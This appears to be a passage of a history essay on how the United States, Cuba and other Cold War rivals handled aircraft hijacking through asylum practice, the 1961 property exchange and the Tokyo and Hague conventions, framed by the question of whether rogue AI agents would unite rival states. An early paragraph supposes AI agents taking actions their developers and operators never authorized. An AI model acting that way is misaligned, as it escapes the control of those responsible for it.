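# How Cold War rivals cooperated against aircraft hijacking, and whether rogue AI agents would unite rivals in the same way

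## Why a hijacked aircraft was a problem no single country could solve

Aircraft hijacking, which treaties call unlawful seizure, means taking control of an aircraft in flight by force or threat. Between 1963 and 1973, during the Cold War, governments concluded three conventions that dealt with it, in Tokyo, The Hague and Montreal. In 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed that each would return or put on trial anyone who hijacked an aircraft or vessel from the other country.

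The 1973 hijacking accord is the odd one because the United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations. On 3 January 1961 Cuba gave the United States 48 hours to cut its diplomatic and consular staff in Havana to 11 people. President Eisenhower decided the same day to break relations, ending 59 years of formal ties, as Langbart (2015) recounts from State Department files in *The End of the Beginning*. In April a force of Cuban exiles that the CIA had trained and funded landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, and Cuban troops defeated it within two days. Washington then tried again by covert means. *The Bay of Pigs Invasion and its Aftermath, April 1961–October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists propaganda, sabotage and proposals to assassinate Castro among the plans. The accord did not reconcile the two governments. Two days before it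 took effect, Vallimarescu (1973), in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff*, reminded a senior White House official that Washington had stressed, when it agreed to talk, that its overall policy toward Cuba had not changed.

A similar question now arises about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code or sending messages. A *rogue AI agent* is one that takes actions neither its developer nor its operator authorized. Rival governments might come to see rogue agents as a nuisance to them all, or each might take them for the other's weapons. The history of hijacking offers some guidance on which is more likely, but only once it is clear why hijacking was so hard to deal with.

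### One flight and two countries

Suppose an airliner is registered in country A. Like a ship, it has the nationality of the country where it is registered, which is called the *state of registration*. The plane leaves one of A's airports with eighty people on board, all citizens of A. Over the open sea, a passenger shows the pilot a gun and tells him to fly to country B, which broke off relations with A some years ago. The pilot obeys, and on the runway B's police take the man away. B is now the *landing state*, the country where a hijacked aircraft lands and which therefore holds the hijacker.

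A would like to put the man on trial, and its claim looks good because it can plead all the usual grounds for jurisdiction over a crime. *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft* (Lloyd Jones, 1982), a guide for Commonwealth governments considering joining the treaties, sets out these grounds: the act happened on the state's territory, the accused is its citizen, or the victims are. Countries in the English legal tradition often treat an aircraft on the national register as if it were territory.

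It also needs a law that applies on board the aircraft, and countries could not assume they had one. In 1956 an English court heard R. v. Martin, in which the defendants were accused of possessing raw opium on a British aircraft between Bahrain and Singapore. An Act of 1949 let English courts try offences committed on British aircraft, but the judge held that the drug regulations made possession an offence only in England, so there was no offence to try. Parliament later closed this gap. The *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (1963), usually known as the Tokyo Convention, obliges every member country to establish its jurisdiction over offences committed on board aircraft registered there.

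Even if A has the right statute, a court and plenty of witnesses, it has no defendant while the hijacker is in B. A state's laws and courts can deal with acts committed abroad, but, as Lloyd Jones explains, no state may enforce its laws on another's territory. A therefore cannot send police to B to arrest him.

B is holding the hijacker and could probably try him, because a successful hijacking continues in the landing state's airspace until the flight ends. But if the other passengers had overpowered him over the sea and the pilot had still landed in B, no part of the crime would have taken place there. Lloyd Jones considers almost exactly this case and finds that B would have none of the traditional links to the crime. Unless B had passed a special law, its prosecutors could not charge him with hijacking. Any prosecution would also depend on witnesses who had gone home to a country with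 which B was not in contact.

If the hijacker is a citizen of country C, then C can also claim the right to try him, and neither the Tokyo Convention nor the later Hague Convention ranks such claims. He may then go untried even though three countries are entitled to try him, because two cannot get custody of him and the third is unwilling to prosecute.

The law of piracy lets any state try a pirate wherever he committed his crime, but it mostly doesn't cover hijacking, even though the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas extended the definition of piracy to aircraft. Lloyd Jones gives three reasons. Pirates act "for private ends", and most hijackers had political ones. Piracy takes place on the high seas or somewhere else beyond any state's jurisdiction, which excludes a seizure in a country's airspace. And on the likeliest reading of the text, a pirate attacks one ship or aircraft from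 another, whereas a hijacker is already aboard the aircraft he seizes. Even a definition that covered hijacking would not have helped A much, because B could still have chosen not to try the hijacker.

### What A can ask of B

A can only ask B to *extradite* the hijacker, which means handing him over for trial. Customary international law, which is based on the settled practice of states rather than written treaties, doesn't require B to do so, so A has to find a treaty or similar arrangement that binds B. Lloyd Jones writes that there was often no such arrangement between the country that wanted a hijacker back and the country where he had taken refuge.

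Where a treaty does exist, A's request can still fail under the treaty's terms. Extradition treaties generally list the crimes they cover, and a list written before air travel will not mention hijacking. Many also require that the crime took place on the territory of the country making the request, and this hijacking began over the open sea. The Tokyo Convention addresses the territorial requirement by having members treat an offence on board, for purposes of extradition, as if it had also happened on the territory of the state of registration. Under the same article, however, nothing else in the convention creates an obligation to grant extradition, so if B had no duty to extradite to A before, it still has none.

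A further obstacle is the *political-offence exception*, which lets a state refuse extradition when the crime was political. The exception is reasonable, because a government that hands over another country's rebels and dissidents is helping to punish them for their opinions and may be sending them to their deaths. But B decides for itself whether the crime was political, and B already thinks badly of A. Lloyd Jones writes that states frequently used the exception to avoid extraditing hijackers, and finds this hardly surprising given how many hijackers had a political motive or were fleeing a political system.

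*Asylum* is the protection a country gives to a foreigner who would face persecution at home, usually by letting him stay. It often goes together with the political-offence exception, but the two are separate. The exception applies only when A requests extradition, while asylum settles the man's position in B whether or not A makes a request. A country can also refuse to extradite a hijacker even if it doesn't want him to stay.

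If B refuses, A has no legal remedy, because B has broken no rule. A can protest, cut off trade or threaten force, but if it has already broken off relations with B, it has used much of this pressure, and few governments would start a war over one hijacker. A can search passengers before they board without B's help, and governments did come to rely on searches. But searches do nothing about a hijacker who is already in B, or about flights from airports that A does not control.

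When neither side has an embassy, even delivering the request takes some arranging. States usually rely on a *protecting power*, a third country that represents one state's interests in another when the two have no relations. Switzerland did this for the United States in Havana until the embassies reopened on 20 July 2015, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swiss protecting power mandates for the United States and Cuba* (2023). Communist Czechoslovakia represented Cuba's interests in Washington at the time of the accord, as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1973) shows. A protecting power can deliver A's request and return with B's answer, but it cannot make B change that answer.

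One way around the deadlock is a duty to *extradite or prosecute*, which the Hague Convention of 1970 later included. Under this duty, a state that holds a suspect must either hand him over or submit the case to its own prosecutors. B can still refuse A's request, which matters to a government that despises A's courts or takes pride in giving asylum, but it can no longer do nothing. A gives up trying the man in its own courts, but he may still be tried in B's.

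A state that neither punishes hijackers nor returns them is a *safe haven*. A safe haven limits what A and B can achieve by agreement, because a hijacker can order the pilot to fly there if the plane has enough fuel. An effective rule would have to bind nearly every country with a runway, which required much larger negotiations.

These took place under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that says it now helps 193 countries cooperate on air transport. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which 54 nations drafted, established the agency and, according to ICAO, set out the core principles of international air transport.

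### What the hijacker wants

The hijacker's motive matters a good deal because it affects how B sees him and therefore what B will agree to.

He may want to *escape*. A forbids its citizens to leave, or its police are looking for him, and an aircraft is the quickest way across the border. If B dislikes A's government, it sees him as a refugee who used the only means he had. Asylum and the political-offence exception exist for people in roughly his position, although most of them do not take seventy-nine other people with them against their will.

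The hijacker may instead want to *travel to a sympathetic country*. He was free to live in A but admires B's government and would like to join it, or he counts on B to protect him from A's police. To the pilot this is the same as an escape, but A may call the hijacker a criminal while B calls him a comrade. After questioning him, B may also find that he is an ordinary fugitive or is mentally ill.

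A hijacker who wants *ransom* threatens the passengers or the aircraft until somebody pays, and then needs a place to land with the money. B has less reason to protect him than to protect the other hijackers, because he has no cause that B could share and he better fits the "private ends" requirement of piracy law. But B may have no agreement under which to send him back, and that can be reason enough for him to choose B.

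The last kind is *political hostage-taking*, in which hijackers hold the passengers to force a government to do something, such as release prisoners, and to draw attention to their cause. The government under pressure may be neither A's nor B's. The landing state may be tempted to let the hijackers go, either because it sympathizes with their cause or because it fears that their supporters would retaliate for a trial.

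Some hijackings were of more than one kind. A fugitive, for example, might demand a ransom on his way to a country whose politics meant nothing to him. He still had to choose where to land, and he had a better chance of avoiding prison in a country on bad terms with his own. Lloyd Jones observes that hijackers frequently tried to exploit such political antipathy between states.

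## Each side shelters the other's hijackers, 1947 to 1963

The first hijackers of the Cold War were trying to escape communist countries. From July 1947, people seized aircraft in Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and made the pilots fly to Austria, Italy or the western part of Germany. Communist parties were tightening their hold on Eastern Europe, and other people fled by walking through forests or swimming across rivers. Western governments gave asylum to those who escaped, including the hijackers, and were not much concerned about how they had got out.

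When Czechoslovakia asked for a hijacker back, Washington replied that neither a treaty nor general international law gave any basis for extraditing him, and that it never took criminal action against political offenders, who fled by whatever means they could find. The legal point was sound, but no law required the United States to welcome hijackers. It welcomed them because it regarded hijacking as a legitimate way to escape. It held this view for about twenty years, until a surge in hijackings of its own aircraft led it to propose that no hijacker should receive asylum.

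### The flights out of Cuba

In 1958 Fulgencio Batista still ruled Cuba, and Fidel Castro's rebels were shooting at airliners that crossed the territory they held. Batista's government ordered pilots to keep flying over it and drafted some of them to bring in weapons from the Dominican Republic. More than two dozen pilots flew their aircraft to the United States and asked for asylum. On 13 April Captain Charles Villamar left Havana for Santa Clara with twelve passengers but flew to Miami instead, without telling them where they were going. The passengers went home, and Villamar and his two crew members received asylum. This was not strictly a hijacking, because Villamar had threatened nobody, and the press reported that the crew had stolen its own plane.

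Castro's rebels also hijacked aircraft. They boarded flights of the national airline, Cubana, as ordinary passengers and took a quarter of its planes to airstrips they controlled. This showed the public that Batista could not protect his transport system. After the rebels took power in January 1959, they had to deal with the airline's losses themselves.

Between April 1959 and the summer of 1961, hijackers took twelve planes out of Cuba. Most landed in Miami and the others in Key West, New York and Jamaica. Many of the hijackers had worked for Batista and feared what the new government would do to them. Cuba put armed soldiers on its flights, one of the earliest attempts at using sky marshals, but this largely failed. Some hijackers disarmed the soldiers without hurting anyone, while others exchanged fire with them in flight.

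On one flight the hijackers murdered the guard. The United States gave asylum to the nine people responsible for the seizure and neither extradited them nor put them on trial. American courts may have had no jurisdiction over a killing aboard a Cuban aircraft. If so, only a Cuban court could have tried the nine, and Washington would not send anyone back to Castro.

### The first hijackings to Havana

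On 1 May 1961, less than two weeks after the defeat at the Bay of Pigs, a small National Airlines plane with eight passengers took off from Marathon, Florida, for Key West. A passenger went into the cockpit with a weapon and told the pilot to fly to Havana. He had bought his ticket under a name that alluded to Cofresí, a Puerto Rican buccaneer of the early nineteenth century. *Aircraft Hijacking*, a 1970 history of the American response to hijacking by John Volpe, the US Secretary of Transportation, and John Stewart, a government aviation lawyer, still identifies him as a Cuban exile named Elphi Crosisi. The hijacker was Antulio Ortiz Ramirez, a Puerto Rican who had gone to Cuba some years earlier to join Castro's rebels and had ended up in a Cuban jail.

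In the second hijacking, the United States lost a much more valuable aircraft. On 24 July Wilfredo Roman Oquendo, a Cuban-born American citizen and nightclub waiter, seized an Eastern Air Lines Electra flying from Miami. When it landed in Havana, a crowd cheered and young militiamen saluted because they were expecting the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. According to Time's *Aviation*, the pilots stayed in the cockpit and threw switches and circuit breakers at random to make it harder for the Cubans to restart the engines. Oquendo reportedly told Cuban intelligence that the Americans had taken six Cuban planes and that he was bringing one of theirs.

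He had a point, because hijackers and defectors had brought ten small planes and boats from Cuba to Florida, and a court there had ordered them seized to benefit a local creditor of the Cuban government. So Cuba was losing the planes and boats as well as the people who took them. It now had a $3.5 million American airliner, which it kept while it waited for its own property.

On 3 August an ex-convict and his teenage son seized a Continental Airlines flight from Los Angeles to Houston. They wanted to go to Cuba, but security officers stopped them in El Paso, Texas, after a shootout on the tarmac. Another hijacker did reach Cuba on 9 August. This made four attempts to hijack American aircraft in little over three months.

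The United States was now in the position Cuba had been in for two years. Its citizens had been held at gunpoint in the air, and it could not get the hijackers back. In practice, it still treated men who hijacked planes to escape Castro as refugees and those who did so to join him as criminals. There was some basis for the distinction, because Americans could leave their country without hijacking a plane and many Cubans could not, but the passengers faced the same risk in either direction.

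### What each government suspected

Each government thought the other's secret service was behind the hijackings. When the Cubana plane with a badly wounded soldier aboard landed in Miami on 3 July, Havana radio called the hijacking an act of international piracy and blamed the CIA. At an Organization of American States conference in August, Ernesto "Che" Guevara, who led the Cuban delegation, described the loss of Cuba's air fleet as part of an American political and economic campaign.

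The Cubans had reason to suspect the CIA, which had organized an invasion of their country that April. The United States had tried none of the people who hijacked Cuban aircraft, even those who had killed or wounded someone in the process, and its courts were letting creditors keep the planes. But all of this could also be expected if the hijackers had acted on their own and the US government was merely glad to have them, and none of it connects the CIA with any particular flight.

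The American case was weaker. Ramirez told his pilot that he was one of Castro's secret agents and that the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo had offered him $100,000 to kill Castro. He was not an agent, and it would have been odd for Cuba to employ a man it had once jailed. Oquendo did belong to Castro's 26 July Movement. He hijacked his plane on the eve of a Cuban national holiday, and Ramirez had hijacked his on May Day, but an admirer of the revolution might have picked those dates without instructions. Castro's refusal to return the Electra looked hostile, but the planes and boats that Florida was holding gave him an obvious motive.

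In response, Senator Clair Engle asked whether a Cuban conspiracy behind the hijackings would be an act of war, and Senator Bridges said it certainly would. Engle was referring to both the Electra and El Paso hijackings, although the El Paso hijackers were an American father and son. Representative Emanuel Celler wanted a naval and air blockade, and the *Los Angeles Times* called for military force. President Kennedy told legislators to stay calm when they did not have the facts. The *New York Times* saw the hijackings as a kind of contagious madness that had little to do with Cuba, and most, if not all, of the men who reached Havana that summer do seem to have had some mental illness.

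Three days after the Electra landed in Havana, a CIA official wrote in a memorandum, *'Hijacking' of Aircraft by Cubans* (1961), that he had spoken to Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA). The memorandum records a promise to give the FAA any message traffic about hijacking. The CIA was evidently looking for information, but the promise doesn't show that it had found a Cuban plot. Later in the decade, a House subcommittee took testimony on the question, and none of it suggested that Cuba had promoted or supported the hijackings.

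### The exchange of August 1961

The two governments made a deal despite their suspicions. On 2 August the United States declared at the United Nations that it would return all hijacked property, according to *International Law* (1962), a note in the Duke Law Journal. On 3 August, within hours of the shootout in El Paso, Cuba sent Washington a message through the Swiss embassy. Cuba offered to guarantee the immunity of American boats and planes if the United States would do the same for Cuban ones, and Washington agreed.

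On 15 August a Cuban patrol vessel that three defectors had taken to Miami sailed back to Havana. The Electra flew home the next day. A State Department spokesman insisted that this was "definitely not a swap", though a journalist remarked that it looked like one in every other way. Admitting to a trade would have meant admitting that the United States had bargained with a government with which it had broken diplomatic relations in January.

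The promise soon hurt American claimants. The captain and crew of the freighter *Bahia de Nipe*, which was carrying sugar from Cuba to the Soviet Union, changed course to ask for political asylum and arrived at Norfolk, Virginia, on 17 August. Five sets of claimants went to court over the ship or its cargo. A subsidiary of the United Fruit Company claimed the sugar as its own because Cuba had nationalized its plantations. The shipping company Mayan Lines already had a court-approved $500,000 settlement with Cuba, in which Cuba's lawyer had expressly waived immunity.

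The State Department nonetheless asked the court to treat the ship as immune. Coast Guard officers, acting on executive orders, stopped a US marshal from seizing it. Two courts found that the officers had no legal authority to do so, but the courts accepted the claim of immunity. On 11 September Kennedy himself told the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court that the ship had to be released without further delay, and it sailed on 15 September. The Duke note attributes the government's unusual interest in the case to the hijackings and the declaration at the United Nations. Washington had prevented a repeat of the Florida case, in which a creditor was able to keep Cuban property and Cuba kept an airliner as a result.

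In a confidential note, Cuba had also made the more ambitious proposal that both governments commit to immediately returning the people responsible for a seizure to the country that owned the ship or aircraft. It argued that this would be the most effective way to stop such acts. The Kennedy administration refused. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, admitted that the United States had turned down essentially the same proposal it was by then making to Cuba.

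Officials probably refused because they did not want to commit themselves to sending back Cubans whom they regarded as refugees. Richard Witkin, the aviation reporter of the *New York Times*, argued publicly that returning every hijacker automatically would weaken political asylum. A mutual duty to return hijackers would also have fallen mainly on Washington, because hijackers had taken twelve planes out of Cuba in a little over two years, and only three had reached Cuba from the United States. In return, Washington would have received a handful of men, at least one of whom Cuba had already jailed. By refusing, the administration gave up a deterrent against future hijackings, but in August 1961 it had little reason to expect hundreds of them.

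### Guevara's proposal

Cuba tried once more that month, this time in person. The Organization of American States was meeting at Punta del Este in Uruguay to launch the Alliance for Progress, Kennedy's aid programme for Latin America. Guevara wanted to speak to Richard Goodwin, an assistant special counsel to Kennedy who was with the American delegation. Brazilian and Argentine diplomats tried throughout the conference to arrange a meeting, but Goodwin avoided him. After the conference, Goodwin went to a birthday party in Montevideo, and Guevara arrived there at about two in the morning on 18 August.

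They talked for about three hours, with a Brazilian and an Argentine interpreting. Goodwin said at the start that he had no authority to speak for his government, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting confirms. Two accounts survive from the following days. One is Goodwin's memorandum to Kennedy of 22 August, which The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reprinted in 2001 after its declassification. In the other, *Telegram from the Brazilian Secretary of State for External Relations*, Arinos (1961) passed on to his president what the Brazilian interpreter had told him.

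The two accounts largely agree on hijacking. Guevara said that Cuba had not been responsible for any of the seizures. He described the first hijacker as a good boy who had acted on his own and was now in jail. He said the Cubans suspected that a provocateur had carried out the latest one, and Goodwin's memorandum adds in brackets that this meant a CIA agent. Guevara feared that further thefts would be very dangerous. According to Arinos, Goodwin replied that the story about a provocateur could not be true, but Goodwin's own summary omits this reply. Guevara's denial is weak evidence, since a guilty government would have denied responsibility too. Still, it was the first time an American official had heard the denial directly from a senior Cuban, and the exchange gave each side some idea of how the other saw the hijackings.

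Guevara wanted to discuss much more than hijacking. He told Goodwin that Cuba knew an understanding with the United States was impossible, but that it would like a *modus vivendi*, a way to coexist without settling their quarrel. Cuba could not return the American property it had expropriated, but it could pay for it in trade. It could promise not to ally politically with the Soviet bloc or attack the American naval base at Guantánamo. It would hold elections, but only after setting up a one-party state. With evident reluctance, he indicated that Cuba could also discuss its revolution's activities in other countries.

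He knew that no American president could announce negotiations on such matters, so he suggested that the two governments begin with the theft of aircraft, a lesser subject that the American public would accept. Goodwin took this to mean that talks about planes would be cover for more serious ones.

That made hijacking useful to Cuba for reasons that had little to do with air safety, and it probably did not help the proposal in Washington. Officials who might have liked an agreement on hijackers for its own sake now had to consider that any talks about it would be a first step towards accepting Castro. Goodwin wrote a second paper, on Cuba policy, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant Special Counsel (Goodwin) to President Kennedy*. In it he took the conversation as further evidence that Cuba was under severe economic strain, that the Soviet Union would not make the large effort needed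 to rescue it, and that Cuba wanted an understanding. This could be read as a reason to negotiate or to wait for Castro to weaken further. The administration turned the offer down and continued its covert campaign against him.

### Hijacking becomes an American crime

The United States had declined to deal with hijackers by agreement, so it had to rely on its own laws, which did not yet mention hijacking. Prosecutors who wanted to charge the men in Havana had to consider other offences, such as kidnapping, the interstate transportation of persons and assault with a deadly weapon.

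Even ordinary crimes on aircraft had raised problems of jurisdiction. In 1950 a federal court heard the case of a passenger named Cordova, who had fought with another passenger on an American aircraft over the high seas and then attacked the captain. Volpe and Stewart recount that the court dismissed the case because the law covered crimes on a "vessel" on the high seas, and an aircraft flying above them was not one. Congress closed that gap, but over land, jurisdiction still belonged to whichever state the aircraft was flying over. On 8 July 1961 a drunken passenger attacked the captain of a United Air Lines flight with a knife, probably over Nevada. Nobody could decide which state's law applied, and he got 90 days in a Los Angeles jail for being drunk in public.

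The hijackings gave Congress a reason to hurry. Four days after Oquendo seized the Electra, the FAA made it a violation to carry a concealed weapon on an airliner or to interfere with the crew, but it could impose only a civil penalty of up to $1,000. On 5 September Kennedy signed a law that made "aircraft piracy" a federal crime, defined as seizing or taking control of an aircraft in flight by force, violence or the threat of either, and "with wrongful intent". The punishment was at least twenty years in prison, and in some circumstances death. The law also punished attacks on the crew and the carrying of concealed weapons, and it let airlines turn away passengers they believed would endanger a flight. Congress took the word "piracy" from the newspapers, and the committee specified in its report on the bill that the law of piracy at sea should not influence the word's meaning.

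Halaby described the practical measures to a Senate subcommittee. Airlines were to lock the cockpit door, which was so light that a heavy man could charge through it, and have a senior employee watch passengers board. They could also arm crew members who were proficient with a pistol. The government offered a $10,000 reward for information about planned hijackings. Halaby had considered searching every passenger on flights with enough fuel to reach Cuba, but he pictured the queue at Miami airport and called the idea "a very drastic step". In March 1962 the Attorney General, Robert Kennedy, swore in the first American sky marshals.

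No hijacker seized an American airliner in 1962, 1963 or 1964. It is hard to say how much the new measures contributed, because they followed a wave of only four attempts, which may have ended by itself. The threat of twenty years in prison also meant little to a hijacker who expected to stay in Havana. Hijackers who came from Cuba to the United States had little to fear from the new law, because American policy towards them did not change.

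### The Tokyo Convention

The United States also took the problem to ICAO, where lawyers had been working for some years on gaps in the law on crimes aboard aircraft, like the one the Cordova case had exposed. Lloyd Jones writes that ICAO's Legal Committee had a draft convention ready in 1959, two years before anyone hijacked an American plane to Cuba. The United States wanted to add hijacking to the convention, and an early American draft would have required member states to extradite and punish hijackers.

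This is hard to reconcile with Washington's 1961 answer to Cuba. Read literally, such an article would have obliged the United States to send back Cubans as well, if both countries had joined. The Tokyo conference did not adopt the article. The treaty that governments signed there on 14 September 1963 is mainly about jurisdiction and deals with hijacking in a single article.

Articles 1 and 2 apply the treaty to crimes on board civil aircraft and to acts that endanger the flight or good order on board, whether or not they are crimes. The treaty excludes military, customs and police aircraft. It lists no crimes and, as Lloyd Jones points out, does not require members to prohibit any particular conduct, so a country could join without making hijacking an offence. Members also need not act on penal laws that are political or based on racial or religious discrimination, unless safety requires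 it. A law against leaving the country without permission might well count as political.

**Who may try the offender.** Article 3 requires the state of registration to establish its jurisdiction, and other states keep whatever jurisdiction their own laws give them. Article 4 bars those other states from interfering with a plane flying over them in order to enforce their criminal law, except in certain cases, such as when the offence has an effect on the state's territory, involves one of its citizens or residents, or threatens its security.

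**What the commander may do.** Before 1963 a captain who tied up a violent passenger could not be sure which country's law applied to his actions. Articles 5 to 10 let him restrain anyone he has reasonable grounds to believe has committed an offence or endangered the flight. He can order the crew to help and ask passengers to do the same. Crew and passengers may also act without his permission if safety requires immediate action. He may put the offender off at the next landing or, if the offence is serious, hand him over to the police of any member state. Nobody who takes such measures reasonably is liable for them. These powers are of little use to a captain held at gunpoint, but they matter if the passengers or crew overpower the hijacker.

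Article 11 applies when someone on board has hijacked an aircraft or is about to. Members must take all appropriate measures to restore control to the lawful commander or help him keep it. The country where the plane lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable, and must return the aircraft and its cargo to whoever is entitled to them. Volpe and Stewart say these provisions resulted from American efforts and trace them to the hijackings of 1961.

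Under Article 13, the landing state must take a suspected hijacker into custody if it judges that the circumstances warrant it. It must then make a preliminary inquiry, report its findings to the state of registration and the suspect's own country, and say whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction. It may decline to do so, and the treaty does not oblige it to prosecute the suspect or, as Article 16 makes clear, to extradite him.

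If both the United States and Cuba had belonged to the convention when Oquendo landed in Havana, Cuba would have had to let the passengers leave and return the Electra, but it could have done as it liked with Oquendo. The two governments arranged almost exactly this for themselves in August 1961, and the convention gave the rest of the world the same terms. The chief American negotiator later said that the convention had left "major gaps" in the law on hijacking.

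Even this modest treaty took more than six years to enter into force, which required twelve ratifications and then a ninety-day wait. The United States signed it in 1963 but did not ratify it until 1969, and its ratification brought the treaty into force on 4 December that year. Volpe and Stewart attribute the American decision to the alarming rise in hijackings in 1968 and 1969. There had been little urgency before then, as hijackers seized four American airliners in 1965 and none in 1966. Britain, too, ratified only in November 1968. Joining could also require new legislation. A country might have to extend its criminal law to its aircraft abroad, and Congress had to amend the Federal Aviation Act again before the United States could meet all its obligations.

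Just over thirty states belonged to the convention by the end of 1970, and 106 belonged ten years later. Cuba was not an early member, so the treaty gave Washington no claim on it, though most of Washington's hijackers were going there. The Soviet Union did not join until 1988.

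## The surge in hijackings and the Hague and Montreal conventions, 1968 to 1971

In 1968 hijackers began taking American aircraft to Cuba again, much more often than in 1961. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose figures appear in Volpe and Stewart, counted 18 successful hijackings of American aircraft that year, 13 of airliners and five of smaller planes. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner in the previous two years, and in 1969 hijackers took 33.

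The FAA set up a task force in February 1969, and the public sent in suggestions. The ten most frequent included free flights to Cuba for anyone who wanted to go, and a replica of Havana airport in Florida. American soldiers dressed as Cuban militiamen would staff the replica and arrest the hijackers.

Worldwide totals vary by source. In *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a chapter of his guide for Commonwealth governments, Lloyd Jones counts 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. The 1969 total is also given as 85, including 40 American aircraft. In *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, Poulantzas (1971) counts 30 completed or attempted hijackings in 1968, 24 of them bound for Cuba.

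These figures conflict less than they seem to. The count of 40 American aircraft probably includes failed attempts, which the FAA's 33 leaves out. The FAA recorded 11 failed attempts in 1968 and 1969 combined, so the difference would be explained if seven of them were in 1969. The other gaps are small, and compilers had no complete official list, since Poulantzas found even ICAO's tables incomplete. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers tried to seize 326 aircraft worldwide, or one every five or six days.

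The United States was still the main victim, but no longer the only one. Colombia had the second most attempts in 1969, with 14. ICAO counted 118 seizures and 14 cases of sabotage or armed attack between January 1969 and June 1970. These incidents involved the airlines of 47 countries and passengers of 83 nationalities, and 96 people died.

### From transport to hostages

Most of these hijackers wanted to reach a particular place. Once the plane landed there, they had no reason to hold the passengers, who usually went home soon afterwards.

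In July 1968 three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist-Leninist organization, used a hijacking to take hostages they could bargain with. They seized a Boeing 707 of the Israeli airline El Al on its way from Rome to Tel Aviv and had it flown to Algiers. Twelve Israeli men remained captive there for about a month, until Israel agreed to release Arab prisoners in exchange.

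The method worked again in the summer of 1970. Six members of another Palestinian group hijacked an Olympic Airways plane and threatened to blow it up at Athens airport unless Greece freed seven Arab prisoners. Greece promised to release them within a month and, Poulantzas reports, did so.

On 6 September 1970 the PFLP seized three airliners. Its members took an American TWA plane and a Swissair plane, carrying a total of 305 passengers and crew, to a desert airstrip near Zarqa in Jordan. They took a Pan American jumbo jet to Beirut and then to Cairo, let everyone off and blew it up. They also tried to hijack an El Al flight from Amsterdam but failed, and one of the hijackers, Leila Khaled, was taken into British custody. Three days later the PFLP brought a British airliner to the desert as well, which is why some accounts list three aircraft and others four.

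The PFLP wanted Britain, Switzerland and West Germany to release seven prisoners. It let about 80 women, children and old people go from the first two planes and kept the other passengers. It blew up the aircraft before its own ultimatum expired. The hostages eventually came home, and all seven prisoners went free. The hijackings also set off open fighting between the Jordanian army and the Palestinian guerrillas, and Poulantzas thinks the hijackings damaged the Palestinian cause.

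Hijackings to Havana were mostly a problem for airlines that flew near Cuba, but hostage-taking gave more governments a reason to worry. A group that wanted prisoners released could seize any airliner carrying passengers who would be useful as hostages. Switzerland became a target because it had jailed some Palestinians.

Not every government treated every hijacker as an enemy, however, and one hijacking worsened relations between two rivals, India and Pakistan. Early in 1971 two members of the Kashmir Liberation Front took an Indian airliner to Lahore in Pakistan and demanded the release of 36 people. India refused, and the hijackers blew up the plane. Pakistan had granted them asylum and had not returned the aircraft at once. India then closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft, and the two countries took the dispute to ICAO's Council and the International Court of Justice.

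The UN Security Council responded to the September seizures within days. On 9 September it adopted Resolution 286 by consensus, calling for the immediate release of all passengers and crews and asking states to take all possible legal steps against further hijackings. On 25 November the General Assembly passed Resolution 2645 by 105 votes to none, with eight abstentions. It condemned hijacking "without exception whatsoever" and called on states either to prosecute and punish hijackers or to extradite them. The resolution wasn't binding, but the vote showed that a treaty might now attract both sides of the Cold War.

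### The American proposal to end asylum

The United States had been working towards such a treaty for two years. In September 1968 ICAO's Assembly, meeting in Buenos Aires, resolved that the hijacking article of the Tokyo Convention was not a complete remedy and asked the agency's Council to study other remedies. In November Frank Loy, a deputy assistant secretary of state, went to ICAO in Montreal with an American proposal for a protocol to that convention. Under it, members would deny political asylum to every hijacker and either try him or send him back. To make this easier to accept, the proposal barred a country that got its hijacker back from trying him for anything other than the hijacking.

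The State Department had concluded that hijacking had become serious enough to outweigh the right of asylum. It had told Czechoslovakia in the late 1940s that the right of asylum came first, and had told Cuba much the same in 1961, when most hijackers were fleeing communist countries.

Other governments objected for different reasons. Britain and Denmark did not want to give up their freedom to protect people from persecution. Algeria had become a refuge for hijackers from several armed groups. Latin American countries were used to giving asylum to each other's dissidents, and their politicians might well need asylum themselves after a coup.

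In February 1969 a thirteen-member subcommittee of ICAO's Legal Committee, which included neither Cuba nor the Soviet Union, met to draft a hijacking treaty. The American delegation proposed that the landing state should have to extradite a hijacker to the aircraft's state of registration unless he was a citizen of the landing state. According to a State Department letter that Volpe and Stewart reproduce, nobody else supported an unqualified duty to extradite. Only Colombia supported a rule that hijacking should not count as a political offence, and only Colombia and Nigeria supported making the new treaty a legal basis for extradition.

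The majority agreed that hijacking should be a punishable crime but wanted to leave extradition and prosecution to each country's normal practice. The subcommittee therefore drafted a duty to extradite or punish that preserved states' discretion over both. The full Legal Committee approved much the same text in March 1970 and recommended a diplomatic conference.

Without waiting for the conference, the United States negotiated new extradition treaties with friendly countries, including New Zealand, France, Spain and Italy, that listed hijacking as an extraditable crime. Poulantzas writes that the treaties were also meant to establish a presumption that hijacking was an ordinary crime and not a political one. But they were of limited use because few hijackers went to friendly countries such as New Zealand.

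### What moved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had stayed out of ICAO since the agency was founded, but it had never tolerated hijackers. A Soviet court sentenced two Armenians to death for an attempt in September 1961, while the United States was still giving asylum to people who hijacked planes from Cuba. So the change in Soviet policy in 1970 was mainly a willingness to deal with hijacking through an international agency and a treaty with the West.

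Three events of that year usually appear together in explanations of this change, and their dates matter.

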